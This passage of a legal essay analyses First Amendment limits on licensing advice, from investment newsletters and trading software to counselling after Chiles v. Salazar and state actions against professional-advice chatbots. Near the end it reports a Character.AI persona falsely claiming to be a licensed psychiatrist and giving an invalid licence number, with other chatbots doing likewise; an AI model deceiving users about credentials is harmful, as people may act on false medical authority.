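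The D.C. Circuit's *S.E.C. v. Wall Street Pub. Institute, Inc* (1988) reversed that decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wall Street Publishing Institute, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a 1989 brief asking the Supreme Court to leave the ruling alone, sets out the reasoning. The SEC had tried to stop Lowe from publishing, but it wanted this magazine only to disclose who had paid. The appeals court declined to call the articles commercial speech, but said that speech about buying and selling securities "forms a distinct category" over which the government has at least as much power as it has over commercial speech. The court thought regulating the securities market would be infeasible if such speech had full protection.

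The court held that the SEC could require disclosure of payments for advertising and reprints if those payments had bought the coverage. But the agency could not require disclosure of articles that companies supplied free, because policing where a magazine gets its text would interfere with editing.

Like the D.C. Circuit, White would have let the SEC act against deception in print, but his reasoning differed. He focused on the relationship between speaker and listener, whereas the court focused on the subject of the speech. Under the court's approach, the government has extra power over anything a chatbot tells anyone about a stock, even if the answer is impersonal.

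### Software that gives everyone the same signals

Commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, have their own statute and regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). People who advise on them for pay must register as commodity trading advisors. Several publishers of newsletters, websites, manuals and software challenged that requirement and won in *Taucher v. Born*, a 1999 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

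One of them, Robert Miner, sold a program that analysed prices and could suggest when to buy and sell. Users typed in price data and some numerical settings, but nothing about their savings, goals or tolerance for risk. Two people who entered the same figures got the same output. The program could not place a trade.

Judge Ricardo Urbina adopted White's test. The publishers made specific recommendations, but they had no personal contact with customers, who decided for themselves what to do. Requiring the publishers to register therefore regulated speech rather than a profession. Urbina found that the speech had full protection because the publications did not propose a transaction between publisher and reader. The requirement was also a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication, and courts presume such rules are unconstitutional. He held that the registration requirement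 could not apply to these publishers.

Some of his findings suggest that tailoring matters less to the profession than White's words imply. Most commodity advisers used a single system to trade all their clients' accounts, adjusting for account size, and clients learned about the trades from their statements. These advisers differed from Miner mainly in that they controlled other people's money.

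In 2000 the CFTC exempted sellers of standardised advice from registration. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the agency said this advice typically reaches people through media such as books, websites and "non-customized computer software". A chatbot that answers each user's own question would not obviously qualify for the exemption.

### Software that users must obey

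A few months later, another court upheld a registration requirement for a program similar to Miner's. AVCO Financial sold software called Recurrence for as much as $4,500. Customers connected it to a live price feed, and it told them when to buy and sell Swiss franc or Japanese yen futures. Advertisements said that users must follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and needed a "lack of ego". One claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704. The advertisements did not disclose that the results were hypothetical, and trading on the signals produced substantial losses.

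AVCO had never registered, and the trial judge held that it should have because its advice was personalised. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit doubted that the advice was personalised, since AVCO had not learned about its customers' needs or resources. The court also held that the program's output was not commercial speech, because it did more than propose a transaction. Both points favoured AVCO under White's test.

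AVCO still lost on registration. Two of the three judges held that Recurrence, as AVCO marketed it, was not protected speech, because the customer was to be an "automaton" and a signal was meant to cause action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". They thought it made no difference that a person, rather than a wire, carried the signal to a broker. The third judge agreed with the outcome but thought the court should not have reached the constitutional questions.

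Some buyers had used Recurrence as one source of information among others, and the majority said its output to them may well have been protected. The court therefore sent the injunction back to be narrowed to automatic trading systems. It also warned that statements do not lose protection simply because they are commands, since doctors, officers and religious leaders give instructions all the time.

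*Taucher* and *Vartuli* are hard to reconcile. In *Taucher*, Judge Urbina had distinguished an earlier ruling against AVCO because AVCO offered extra advice by telephone and a list of brokers who would trade for its customers. In *Vartuli*, the Second Circuit mentioned those services but relied on how AVCO told people to use the program. Regulators can easily apply that test from advertisements, but it makes protection depend on marketing. A company might gain protection by telling customers to think for themselves while selling them identical signals.

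### Robo-advisers and general chatbots

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks customers about their age, income, goals and tolerance for risk, then uses software to choose a portfolio and usually to manage it. These firms register like other advisers. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff said they owe the same fiduciary duty and suggested they check whether their questionnaires gather enough information to support the advice. An SEC rule on internet advisers, amended in 2024, describes their service as advice that software generates from personal information each client supplies. The SEC therefore treats a program's tailored recommendations as investment advice even if no employee reads the client's answers.

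Robo-advisers have generally accepted registration, but that is little evidence of whether the First Amendment allows the requirement. The majority in *Lowe* similarly reasoned that the newsletters' choice to register in the Act's first year did not show that the law required it.

The SEC has no dedicated AI rule. According to the compliance consultancy InnReg, the agency applies existing duties to the chatbots and recommendation tools of firms it already regulates. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokerage firms, likewise told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. A broker that puts a chatbot on its website is therefore responsible for what the chatbot recommends. FINRA has no such authority over an AI developer that is not a member.

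The SEC has not announced a position on general chatbots that answer investment questions among thousands of others. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees advisers, raised the issue in a February 2026 speech. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* quotes him asking of an AI model, "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" The law firm Proskauer reports that he also listed as unresolved whether an AI agent's output is marketing material or investment advice. In October, the division's director told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That advice is more useful to firms already covered by the Act than to a developer unsure whether the Act applies to it.

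Under the statute, a subscription looks like compensation, but a developer could argue that its business is selling a general tool, not advising on securities. SEC guidance from 1987 weakens that argument because it treats people as being in the business of advising if they give specific investment advice on more than rare occasions.

The publisher's exclusion also fits chatbots poorly, since a chatbot answers when somebody asks and has no issues or schedule. In a 2000 case about software much like Recurrence, the Fifth Circuit held that recommendations triggered by market conditions were not regularly disseminated under similar words in the commodities statute. A chatbot's answers are less closely tied to the market, although many users probably ask what to sell when prices are falling.

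### From an explanation to a trade

Suppose a user asks a general chatbot what an index fund is, and it explains that such a fund holds the shares in a market index and usually charges low fees. No licensing law covers this answer. Even the appeals court that ruled against Lowe would have let him write about interest rates and the economy.

She then asks for a good stock, and the chatbot names the same company it names to everyone. This is the same kind of advice that Lowe's newsletter gave. The statute leaves genuine publishers free to give such advice, and White would have held that the Constitution protects it. But if the company has paid the developer for the recommendation, the 1933 law would require disclosure of the payment.

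Next she says she is 45 and has $60,000 in savings and $15,000 of credit card debt. The chatbot tells her to pay off the debt, keep $15,000 in cash and divide the rest between two named funds. This looks like the personalised advice that *Lowe* left open to regulation. A robo-adviser that gave the same advice would have to register.

The developer's best reply is that a chatbot is like a very large printed table. A book could list portfolios by age, savings and debt, and nobody would call it the reader's adviser. The developer can add that nobody at the company is "directly acquainted" with the user's circumstances, as White put it, or has agreed to look after her affairs. *Taucher* gives this argument some support, because Miner's program also gave a different result for each set of inputs.

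But Miner's inputs were market prices and settings, while hers are facts about her life. Stevens thought publications sold openly do not carry the same dangers of deception and overreaching as personal communications. She receives her answer in private, so no other reader is likely to see it and object. In that respect, the chatbot is closer to Lowe's hotline than to his newsletter. A court applying the statutory line would probably put this answer on the adviser's side.

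Finally, she lets an AI agent buy the funds through her brokerage account. The case for licensing is strongest here because the agent has authority over her money, which the SEC could not show in *Lowe*, and because placing a trade is an act, whether or not the recommendation behind it is protected speech. Under *Vartuli*, the government could require registration even if the agent only displayed instructions that she had promised to follow.

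Brokerages already offer such agents. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that Robinhood began letting customers hand their accounts to an AI agent less than a month before several members of Congress wrote to the SEC about the practice. Their letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked for the agency's views on brokerage services and investment advice delivered by AI agents.

Lowe's distinction between impersonal and personal advice is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the advice can become personal partway through a conversation without any decision by the developer. A newsletter publisher chooses once whether to stay impersonal, but a chatbot user can make the advice personal by mentioning her debts. To keep it impersonal, the developer would have to make the system ignore what she has said, and it might then recommend a fund to someone who would do better to pay off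 a credit card.

### White's test after *Chiles*

White assumed that what a professional tells a client is incidental to practising the profession. The Supreme Court has since weakened that assumption. In 2018 it declined to recognise professional speech as a separate, less protected category, and *Chiles* narrowed the exception for incidental burdens.

White's view seems likely to hold for advisers who manage money, because they do more than speak. An adviser who only makes recommendations is harder to fit within the exception. White's comparison with a contract does not help much, because offer and acceptance create a legal obligation, whereas a client can ignore a recommendation. A challenger would also argue that the Act is content-based under *Reed* because it applies only to advice about securities, and would ask for strict scrutiny.

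The government has two good answers. First, White was writing about who may enter a profession, whereas the 2018 case and *Chiles* concerned what people had to say or could not say to those they served, and neither decision struck down a licensing requirement. Second, the government could cite a 1978 Supreme Court opinion, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice brief, which gave the exchange of information about securities as an example of communication that government may regulate without offending the First Amendment. The remark was made in passing, but it addressed this subject directly.

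The D.C. Circuit's "distinct category" is more vulnerable to challenge than White's test, because the Supreme Court has become unwilling to recognise new kinds of less protected speech. White's protection for impersonal advice is probably stronger after *Chiles* than it was in 1985, but his claim that licensing personal advice needs no First Amendment scrutiny is doubtful. If a chatbot tailors a portfolio to a user but never handles her money, the government may now have to justify the licensing requirement under one of the stricter tests.

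## Professional speech: from informed consent to Chiles v. Salazar

White's concurrence in *Lowe* treated a professional's advice to a client as part of practising the profession, and lower courts later built on that idea. The idea helps a state that wants to control what a chatbot says about a patient's symptoms or a tenant's lease. The Supreme Court has twice refused to give professional speech less protection than other speech. But it also described some kinds of professional regulation that it was leaving alone, and a state defending an output mandate will try to show that the mandate fits one of them.

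### Informed consent in *Casey*

*Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), best known for reaffirming a right to abortion that the Court withdrew in 2022, also included a free speech claim. Before a patient could consent to an abortion, Pennsylvania required a doctor to tell her about the risks of the procedure and of childbirth, and required that she be told about state-published material on the alternatives. The challengers argued that doctors had a right not to deliver this message.

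In one short paragraph of a joint opinion, three justices found no constitutional problem with the law. They agreed that it affected a doctor's right not to speak, but "only as part of the practice of medicine, subject to reasonable licensing and regulation".

That paragraph could support a narrow rule, that a state may require a doctor to explain an operation before performing it, or a much broader one, that whatever a doctor tells a patient is medical practice, which the state may regulate in any reasonable way.

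Several appeals courts took the broader view. In 2013 the Fourth Circuit used White's test to uphold a Virginia county's rules for fortune tellers, reasoning that a psychic who advises a paying client is practising a profession. A year later, two courts upheld bans on conversion therapy for minors, which aims to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Ninth Circuit called the therapy professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. The Third Circuit held that talking to a client was speech, but applied only intermediate scrutiny because the speech was professional.

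These courts still limited how states could regulate professional speech. In 2017, the Eleventh Circuit struck down most of a Florida law that restricted what doctors could ask patients about guns. But by then, a state in much of the country could expect an easier constitutional test if it could show that the speaker was licensed and advising a client.

### *NIFLA* rejects the category

The Supreme Court took up the question in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). A California law targeted crisis pregnancy centres, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. Licensed clinics had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception and abortion to women who qualified. Unlicensed centres had to state that they were not medical facilities. The Cato Institute's *NIFLA v. Becerra* notes that the second notice had to appear on site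 in at least 48-point type and also in advertisements.

The Ninth Circuit had upheld the licensed clinics' notice as a regulation of professional speech. The Supreme Court reversed, 5 to 4. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court had never recognised professional speech as a separate category and that California had given no persuasive reason to do so. If a licence and personal service were enough to reduce protection, he reasoned, states could reduce it for almost any occupation by requiring a licence. He also described governments that had controlled what doctors told patients, such as communist Romania, which tried to raise the birth rate by barring advice on contraception.

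Thomas kept two exceptions. States may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and they may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally burden speech. *Casey* became the main example of the second. Pennsylvania tied its disclosures to an operation, whereas California's notice applied to everyone who walked into a clinic, whether or not they sought a medical procedure. The Court found that the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, because California had exempted most other clinics serving the same women.

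Law professor Erwin Chemerinsky writes in SCOTUSblog that *Casey* and *NIFLA* are difficult to reconcile and that the Court made little effort to do so. In both, a state required a medical provider to tell a pregnant woman about options the provider would rather not mention. The disclosures in *Casey* were linked to an operation, but that difference does not fully explain the decision, since some of Pennsylvania's material concerned adoption and child support. *NIFLA* also left open how closely speech must be connected to conduct before the burden on it counts as incidental. The appeals courts split over that question when they returned to conversion therapy.

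### What Colorado allowed and forbade

Kaley Chiles is a licensed mental health counsellor in Colorado. A 2019 state law bars licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors. It defines the term to include any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The definition also covers efforts to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. The law expressly permits "acceptance, support, and understanding" for a client exploring an identity, and assistance to a client undergoing gender transition. Anyone in Colorado can file a complaint, which can lead to a fine, probation or the loss of a licence.

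Chiles treats her clients only by talking with them. She says that clients set their own goals, and that some are content with their sexuality while others want to reduce unwanted attractions. She agreed that Colorado could ban physical methods such as electric shocks, and challenged the law only as it applied to conversation. The trial court and the Tenth Circuit denied her a preliminary injunction because they thought the law regulated professional conduct and so had to pass only rational-basis review.

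The Supreme Court reversed 8–1 on 31 March 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, first considered whether the law regulated speech as applied to Chiles. Colorado argued that it regulated a treatment, but Gorsuch replied that the First Amendment "is no word game" and that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a treatment. He wrote that a court must look at what the law does in the case at hand, even if the same law usually regulates conduct. He relied partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Court treated a law against supporting terrorist groups as a speech regulation when the government threatened to use it against people who wanted to teach those groups to settle disputes peacefully.

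The law was also viewpoint-based. Chiles could tell a gay teenager that she would help him accept his orientation, but not that she would help him change it. Colorado answered that she could still criticise the law, share information about conversion therapy and refer clients to someone without a licence. Gorsuch accepted this but found it insufficient, because Chiles still could not express the disfavoured view while counselling a client who wanted to hear it.

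### Why the burden was not incidental

Colorado's strongest argument relied on the exception that *NIFLA* had preserved. The state argued that its law mainly regulated treatments and applied to speech only because some treatments consist of words.

Gorsuch said this misunderstood the exception, which does not depend on what a law mostly regulates. Chiles's advice was not tied to unlawful conduct, because her clients could lawfully try to change their behaviour. Colorado had conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give the same advice. The law also differed from an ordinance against outdoor fires, because whether it applied depended on her message.

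He worried about how far the state's theory would reach. If talk therapy is conduct because it is an activity, then teaching and protesting are conduct too.

This part of the opinion probably matters most for AI, because a legislature can no longer expect lenient review just because it calls a chatbot's answers a treatment. NetChoice, a trade group that has challenged many state laws on social media, says Colorado's argument will sound familiar to anyone who follows online speech litigation. However, the opinion helps such challengers only once they have shown that speech is involved, which nobody doubted in the case of a counsellor's words.

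The Court held that the lower courts had not applied "sufficiently rigorous" scrutiny to Colorado's law, and it sent the case back without striking the law down. Lawyers often summarise the decision as requiring strict scrutiny, which is a fair reading of its reasoning but goes further than the holding. Few expect the ban to survive as applied to talk therapy, and SCOTUSblog reported that the Court strongly hinted it would fail.

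### Licensing, informed consent and malpractice

Under *NIFLA*, a state might still justify lighter review with persuasive evidence of a long tradition of regulating the speech in question. Colorado claimed a tradition of regulating "substandard care" and pointed to laws on medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice. Gorsuch would not let the state combine three specific bodies of law into one general power, and then explained why none of them alone resembled Colorado's ban.

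Licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession. A state's interest in those qualifications does not automatically give it power to dictate a professional's point of view. Licensing counsellors is also a recent practice, since the first state bill to do so apparently dates from 1976. This reasoning does not undermine requirements to hold a degree or pass an exam.

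Informed-consent laws regulate speech that accompanies a physical act. Operating without the patient's consent would be an assault, so the state can require doctors to give the explanation that makes consent valid. These laws usually require only factual, uncontroversial information. In Chiles v. Salazar, Colorado was trying to silence an opinion that accompanied no physical act.

In a malpractice suit, the patient must prove that the professional breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury. Gorsuch said that such demanding proof may leave enough "breathing room" for protected speech. Malpractice law also sometimes lets a patient agree to unorthodox treatment. Under Colorado's law, by contrast, the state could punish Chiles without showing that she had hurt anyone, and her clients' consent was no defence. The Court distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's law but did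 not hold that every suit over a professional's words is constitutional.

The opinion hardly discusses the large area between licensing and malpractice. Besides checking qualifications, licensing boards discipline people who are already licensed, sometimes for bad advice and often without proof that it injured a patient. The health law professor M. Gregg Bloche argues in Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* (2026) that *Chiles* puts this discipline in doubt. His examples include doctors who tell patients that vaccines cause autism or that deworming drugs cure Covid-19.

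Bloche thinks malpractice liability is open to challenge too. That seems less likely, because Gorsuch took care to distinguish it. Bloche's concern about boards is harder to dismiss, although a board could still act against a doctor who prescribes the deworming drug, because writing a prescription is more than speech.

### Kagan on rules that take no side

Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote a concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. She called the case "textbook" viewpoint discrimination, and said a law banning only affirming therapy would be just as bad. But she thought a content-based law that took no side would raise "a different and more difficult question".

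Kagan starts from the view that strict scrutiny exists to catch governments that are suppressing ideas. The Court has often relaxed the test for content-based laws that pose no realistic danger of that. In 2024, for instance, it declined to apply strict scrutiny to a viewpoint-neutral restriction on trademarks. Medical care usually involves talking, so rules about it will often refer to what someone says, and many of those rules may have nothing to do with censorship.

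Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, made the strongest reply. She called Kagan's reservation a "mirage" because a standard of care exists to prefer some treatments over others. Rules that stop a dietitian from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, or that require doctors to discourage smoking, take a side. Kagan answered that Jackson's list of threatened regulations contained quite a few neutral ones. The list includes a duty to write a treatment plan, which is clearly neutral, and a ban on guaranteeing a cure, which is less clearly so because it forbids a promise but not a warning that treatment may fail.

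Oddly, Kagan's approach could also make a broader restriction easier to defend. If Colorado had forbidden counsellors to discuss sexual orientation with minors at all, the law would have silenced more speech but might have faced an easier test. Similarly, a state might find it easier to defend a rule against all chatbot advice on drug doses than one against saying that a higher dose can be safe.

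It is not yet clear whether Kagan's view will prevail. Six justices in the majority did not join her, and the majority opinion repeats the general rule that content-based laws get strict scrutiny. Jackson would be at least as lenient as Kagan towards neutral medical rules, which brings the votes for leniency to three.

### Jackson on standards of care

Jackson accepted that Colorado's law restricted speech and favoured one viewpoint, but she disagreed about what makes a restriction incidental. She read *Casey* and *NIFLA* to mean that it depends on the state's objective. If the state is regulating treatment that happens to consist of words, the burden on speech is incidental and courts should not apply heightened scrutiny. In her view, *Casey* came out differently from *NIFLA* because Pennsylvania was regulating the provision of medical care, and it was irrelevant that the care was physical.

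Jackson limited this to what she called professional medical speech, meaning speech by a health professional within a relationship with a patient, on a matter within the profession's expertise, in order to provide care. A doctor who writes an article or gives a public lecture gets full protection. She argued that free speech values carry less weight in the consulting room because patients need competence rather than debate. Patients also cannot easily judge competing medical theories, so their interest in hearing from a doctor extends only to advice that meets the standard of care. This reasoning conflicts directly with the argument for protecting chatbot output based on listeners' interests, at least where a user relies on the answer as medical care.

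Her history is stronger than the majority's in one respect. American medical licensing began as early as 1639, and licensing laws have long governed how doctors practise as well as who may practise. Nineteenth-century courts held doctors liable for harmful advice. By 1911, Colorado's definition of practising medicine covered recommending a treatment. If the relevant tradition is the regulation of medical care, it hardly matters that states were late to license counsellors.

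Jackson also thought the majority's line was arbitrary, since harmful care can come "via speech instead of scalpel". Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* illustrates the same point with the question of whether a state could still forbid therapists from encouraging suicide. A state probably could, because such a rule has a good chance of passing even strict scrutiny, and where assisting a suicide is a crime, the advice may be closely tied to unlawful conduct. Those arguments are weaker for rules against ordinary bad advice, which is far more common.

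The majority's best answer to Jackson comes from the history of psychiatry. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Jackson's approach, courts would have applied only light review to a law of that period forbidding counsellors to affirm gay clients, and would probably have upheld it. Gorsuch wrote that the prevailing standard of care "cannot mark the outer boundary of what they may say tomorrow".

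Jackson responded that a legislature can change its law when medical opinion changes, and that courts can treat a law that departs from medical consensus as a possible pretext for censorship. Neither would have helped a counsellor in 1952, when the hypothetical law would have matched the consensus. But the majority does not say how a state should protect patients from a licensed counsellor whose advice is merely incompetent. Bloomberg Law's *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door*, which defends the ruling, argues that Colorado did more than enforce a standard of care because it tried to shut down a viewpoint. That distinction works well for conversion therapy, where the disagreement is partly moral, but less well for advice about a drug's dose.

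### Occupations that work in words or data

*Speech vs. Conduct* (Edwards, 2026), addressed to nursing regulators, reports that lawsuits against licensing rules multiplied after *NIFLA*. Many came from people who sell information and have no patients. Their cases are in some ways closer to AI than *Chiles* is, because they concern who may produce and deliver an informational product.

Vizaline, a Mississippi company, used software to turn the boundary descriptions in property deeds into drawings laid over satellite photographs, which it sold to small banks. The state's surveying board sued it for surveying without a licence, and a trial judge rejected the company's free speech claim because he thought licensing rules burden speech only incidentally. In *Vizaline v. Tarlton* (2020), the Fifth Circuit revived the claim, holding that *NIFLA* had ended any automatic exemption for licensing rules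 from First Amendment scrutiny. It told the trial court to decide whether Mississippi's licensing rules, as applied to Vizaline, regulated speech or conduct, and did not decide whether the drawings were protected.

The Fourth Circuit was more sympathetic to the state in *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024). A drone photographer in North Carolina wanted to combine aerial pictures into maps that customers could use for measurements, but the surveying board told him he needed a licence. The court classed the requirement as a regulation of professional conduct that incidentally burdened speech, after considering, among other things, whether the speech had economic, legal or safety consequences and whether it took place in public. It applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny and upheld the requirement. A misplaced boundary on a map can cost a landowner a lot of money, which gave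 the state a plausible reason to insist on training.

A third approach came from a dispute over legal advice. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help New Yorkers sued over debts. In 70 to 90 percent of such cases, the defendant never responds and loses by default. New York has a one-page form on which defendants tick their defences, but it uses terms such as "laches" and "unconscionable". The volunteers would have given free advice on whether to respond to the suit and which boxes to tick. Everyone agreed that this would be practising law without a licence.

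A trial judge blocked the state from enforcing its licensing law against the programme in 2022. The Second Circuit vacated that order in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), but it rejected New York's argument that the law regulated conduct. New York had described that conduct as applying legal knowledge to a client's case, which happens before any advice is given. The court noted that the state would not prosecute someone who worked out the advice and kept it to himself. The law applied only when the volunteer spoke, so it regulated speech.

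But the Second Circuit also held that the law was content-neutral. The law covered advice to creditors and debtors alike, on any legal subject, and left everyone free to publish general guides. Whether it applied depended on the purpose and circumstances of the speech, namely whether someone was giving legal advice to a particular client. Under *Reed*, a law that defines speech by its function can be content-based, but the court relied on a 2022 billboard case in which the Supreme Court clarified that such a law is not always content-based. Intermediate scrutiny therefore applied.

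This approach gives a state a manageable test without having to pretend that advice is conduct. Its weak point is the claim of neutrality, because deciding whether a volunteer gave legal advice requires knowing what the volunteer said.

States can lose under intermediate scrutiny, as Texas and Indiana both did. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Texas could not stop a retired veterinarian from emailing advice about animals he had not examined. In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit ruled for an Indiana woman who helps families plan home funerals, after the state said she needed a funeral director's licence to discuss the options with them. Two months later, a federal court in Minnesota ruled for a woman who teaches horse massage, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), the law firm that represented her.

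### The lower courts since *Chiles*

*Chiles* undermines part of the reasoning in *360 Virtual Drone*. The Fourth Circuit gave weight to the general character of the licensing scheme, but the Supreme Court has now said that a law's general character does not settle whether it regulates speech in a given case. The outcome might still stand, because the Fourth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and because the rule concerns qualifications, which the Court in *Chiles* treated as the traditional subject of licensing.

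After a major ruling, the Supreme Court often sends pending cases back to the lower courts for reconsideration. On 20 April 2026 it instead declined to hear the North Carolina drone case and a similar one from a property-mapping company in California, as Suderman (2026) reported for the firm that brought both. It also left the veterinarian's victory in place. A refusal to hear a case does not settle the legal question, but the justices evidently did not think *Chiles* required them to revisit any of these results.

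Doctors have also tried to use the ruling. In *Kory v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's power to discipline doctors for what they tell patients, the lower courts had treated the speech as professional conduct. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case after *Chiles*. In *The Supreme Court Denied Cert in Kory v. Bonta* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer says he will ask the trial court again for an injunction, because *Chiles* removed the basis for the first refusal. He is probably right about the effect of *Chiles*, but he may still lose, because the plaintiffs would have to show that they face a real threat of discipline, which they had difficulty doing on appeal.

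A federal judge in Colorado declined to extend the decision on the day it came out, distinguishing it in *Defending Education v. Sullivan*, according to the Westlaw copy of the Supreme Court's opinion.

Upsolve's second appeal may be the most useful test. On 5 March 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan applied the intermediate scrutiny that the Second Circuit had ordered and dismissed the suit. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026), he found that New York had a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation and that the rules were narrowly tailored. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court refused to review the earlier appeal on 30 March, the day before *Chiles*.

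Upsolve's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2026) object that under Kaplan's ruling, no evidence could ever show that such a licensing law restricts too much speech. The case is now back at the Second Circuit. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* supporting Upsolve says the question is whether the state must prove with evidence that the group's advice harms anyone. Berry and Greenberg (2026) go further in their Cato Institute brief, *Upsolve v. James*, and argue that New York criminalizes a conversation based solely on its content.

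*Chiles* does not clearly answer either argument. Upsolve's volunteers want to speak without a licence, whereas Chiles had one and wanted to say something the state disliked. If the Second Circuit requires evidence, states that restrict advice to licensed people will need records of actual harm, which they may not have for new kinds of adviser.

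## Licensing laws applied to chatbots that act as therapists, doctors or lawyers

Unlike Upsolve's volunteers, a chatbot that gives the same advice cannot go to law school and qualify, but states and private plaintiffs have begun to use licensing laws against AI companies anyway. Some rules forbid chatbots from claiming a licence they lack, while others forbid AI from doing a therapist's work even if it discloses that it is a machine. Some lawsuits also claim that a general-purpose chatbot's everyday answers already amount to practising medicine or law without a licence.

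### False claims to hold a licence

An investigator for Pennsylvania's licensing agency opened an account on Character.AI and searched for "psychiatry". He picked a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", and wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication would help, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Emilie then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

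These facts come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which the state filed against Character Technologies on 1 May. The petition relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which bars unlicensed people from practising medicine or acting so as to "hold forth as authorized to practice medicine and surgery". The Act lets a court stop a violation without proof that anyone was injured. In July, *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reported that the company had until 1 September to respond.

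A claim to hold a licence is speech, and after *Chiles* the state cannot change that by calling the claim the practice of medicine. The First Amendment also does not allow the government to punish every lie. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, which applied even when the liar gained nothing. But the justices distinguished such lies from fraud and the impersonation of officials, where people act on the lie. Someone who thinks a psychiatrist is assessing him may well likewise act on what he hears.

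Fraud does not fit well, because it requires knowing deception and the petition does not allege that anyone at the company knew about Emilie's licence number. The state could instead argue that government may ban misleading commercial speech, but the basic service is free and there was no real assessment to book, which weakens that argument too. Even so, a rule limited to false claims of holding a licence would probably survive strict scrutiny. It would take no side on any medical question and keep no true information from users, and it is hard to think of a narrower way to stop such claims.

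Character Technologies' best defence is that Emilie is fictional. Actors often play doctors, and a statute that punished them for it would be much too broad. The company says its disclaimers tell users to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on characters for professional advice (Levy 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). In *Character flaw*, the law firm McDermott doubts that disclaimers are enough. They seem weak when a character gives a specific false answer to a direct question about the real world.

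The fiction defence is stronger when the user invented the doctor, because that user is unlikely to believe in her credentials. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, describes a reporter's test in which characters on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Where a site had no suitable character, the reporter created one by writing a description. Another user created Emilie, so a visitor had less reason to know that her credentials were false.

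Pennsylvania may be asking for more than its evidence supports. Its petition against Character.AI seeks an order against the unlawful practice of medicine. The governor's announcement, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, says the aim is to stop bots from posing as licensed professionals "and providing medical advice". An order that barred bots from claiming false credentials would be fairly easy to defend. If the order also covered advice from a chatbot that admits to being a machine, it would restrict honest answers.

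California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's ban on impersonating health professionals to AI, a change mentioned in the Ohio House's *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*. The law covers a product's advertising and how it functions, and forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care. A chatbot that identifies itself as software and then suggests a diagnosis does not break this rule. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that in March 2026 New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue.

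These rules are harder to defend when the claim they forbid is less clearly false. Colorado bars companies from marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. A company might one day support that claim about quality with a clinical trial. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would then have to justify suppressing a truthful advertisement. Florida's attorney general avoided part of this problem in June 2026 by suing OpenAI under general consumer protection law. According to McDermott, he accuses the company of violating that law by promoting ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose illness. Florida will presumably have to show that the promotion misled people.

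### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois went further with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect when the governor signed it on 1 August 2025. *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a blog post by levon003, quotes the central rule that a person or company "may not provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services", including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The Act defines these as services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

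The Act also restricts how licensed therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and some record-keeping. Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions* explains that they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 specifically targets AI companies. According to Lopopolo, it bars them from offering chatbots built to deliver mental or behavioural health care, and from claiming or implying that a chatbot can deliver it. Fines run up to $15,000 per violation. Five more states passed laws in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). In November, Ruder counted seven bans in all (*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026).

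| State | Main rule | Date |
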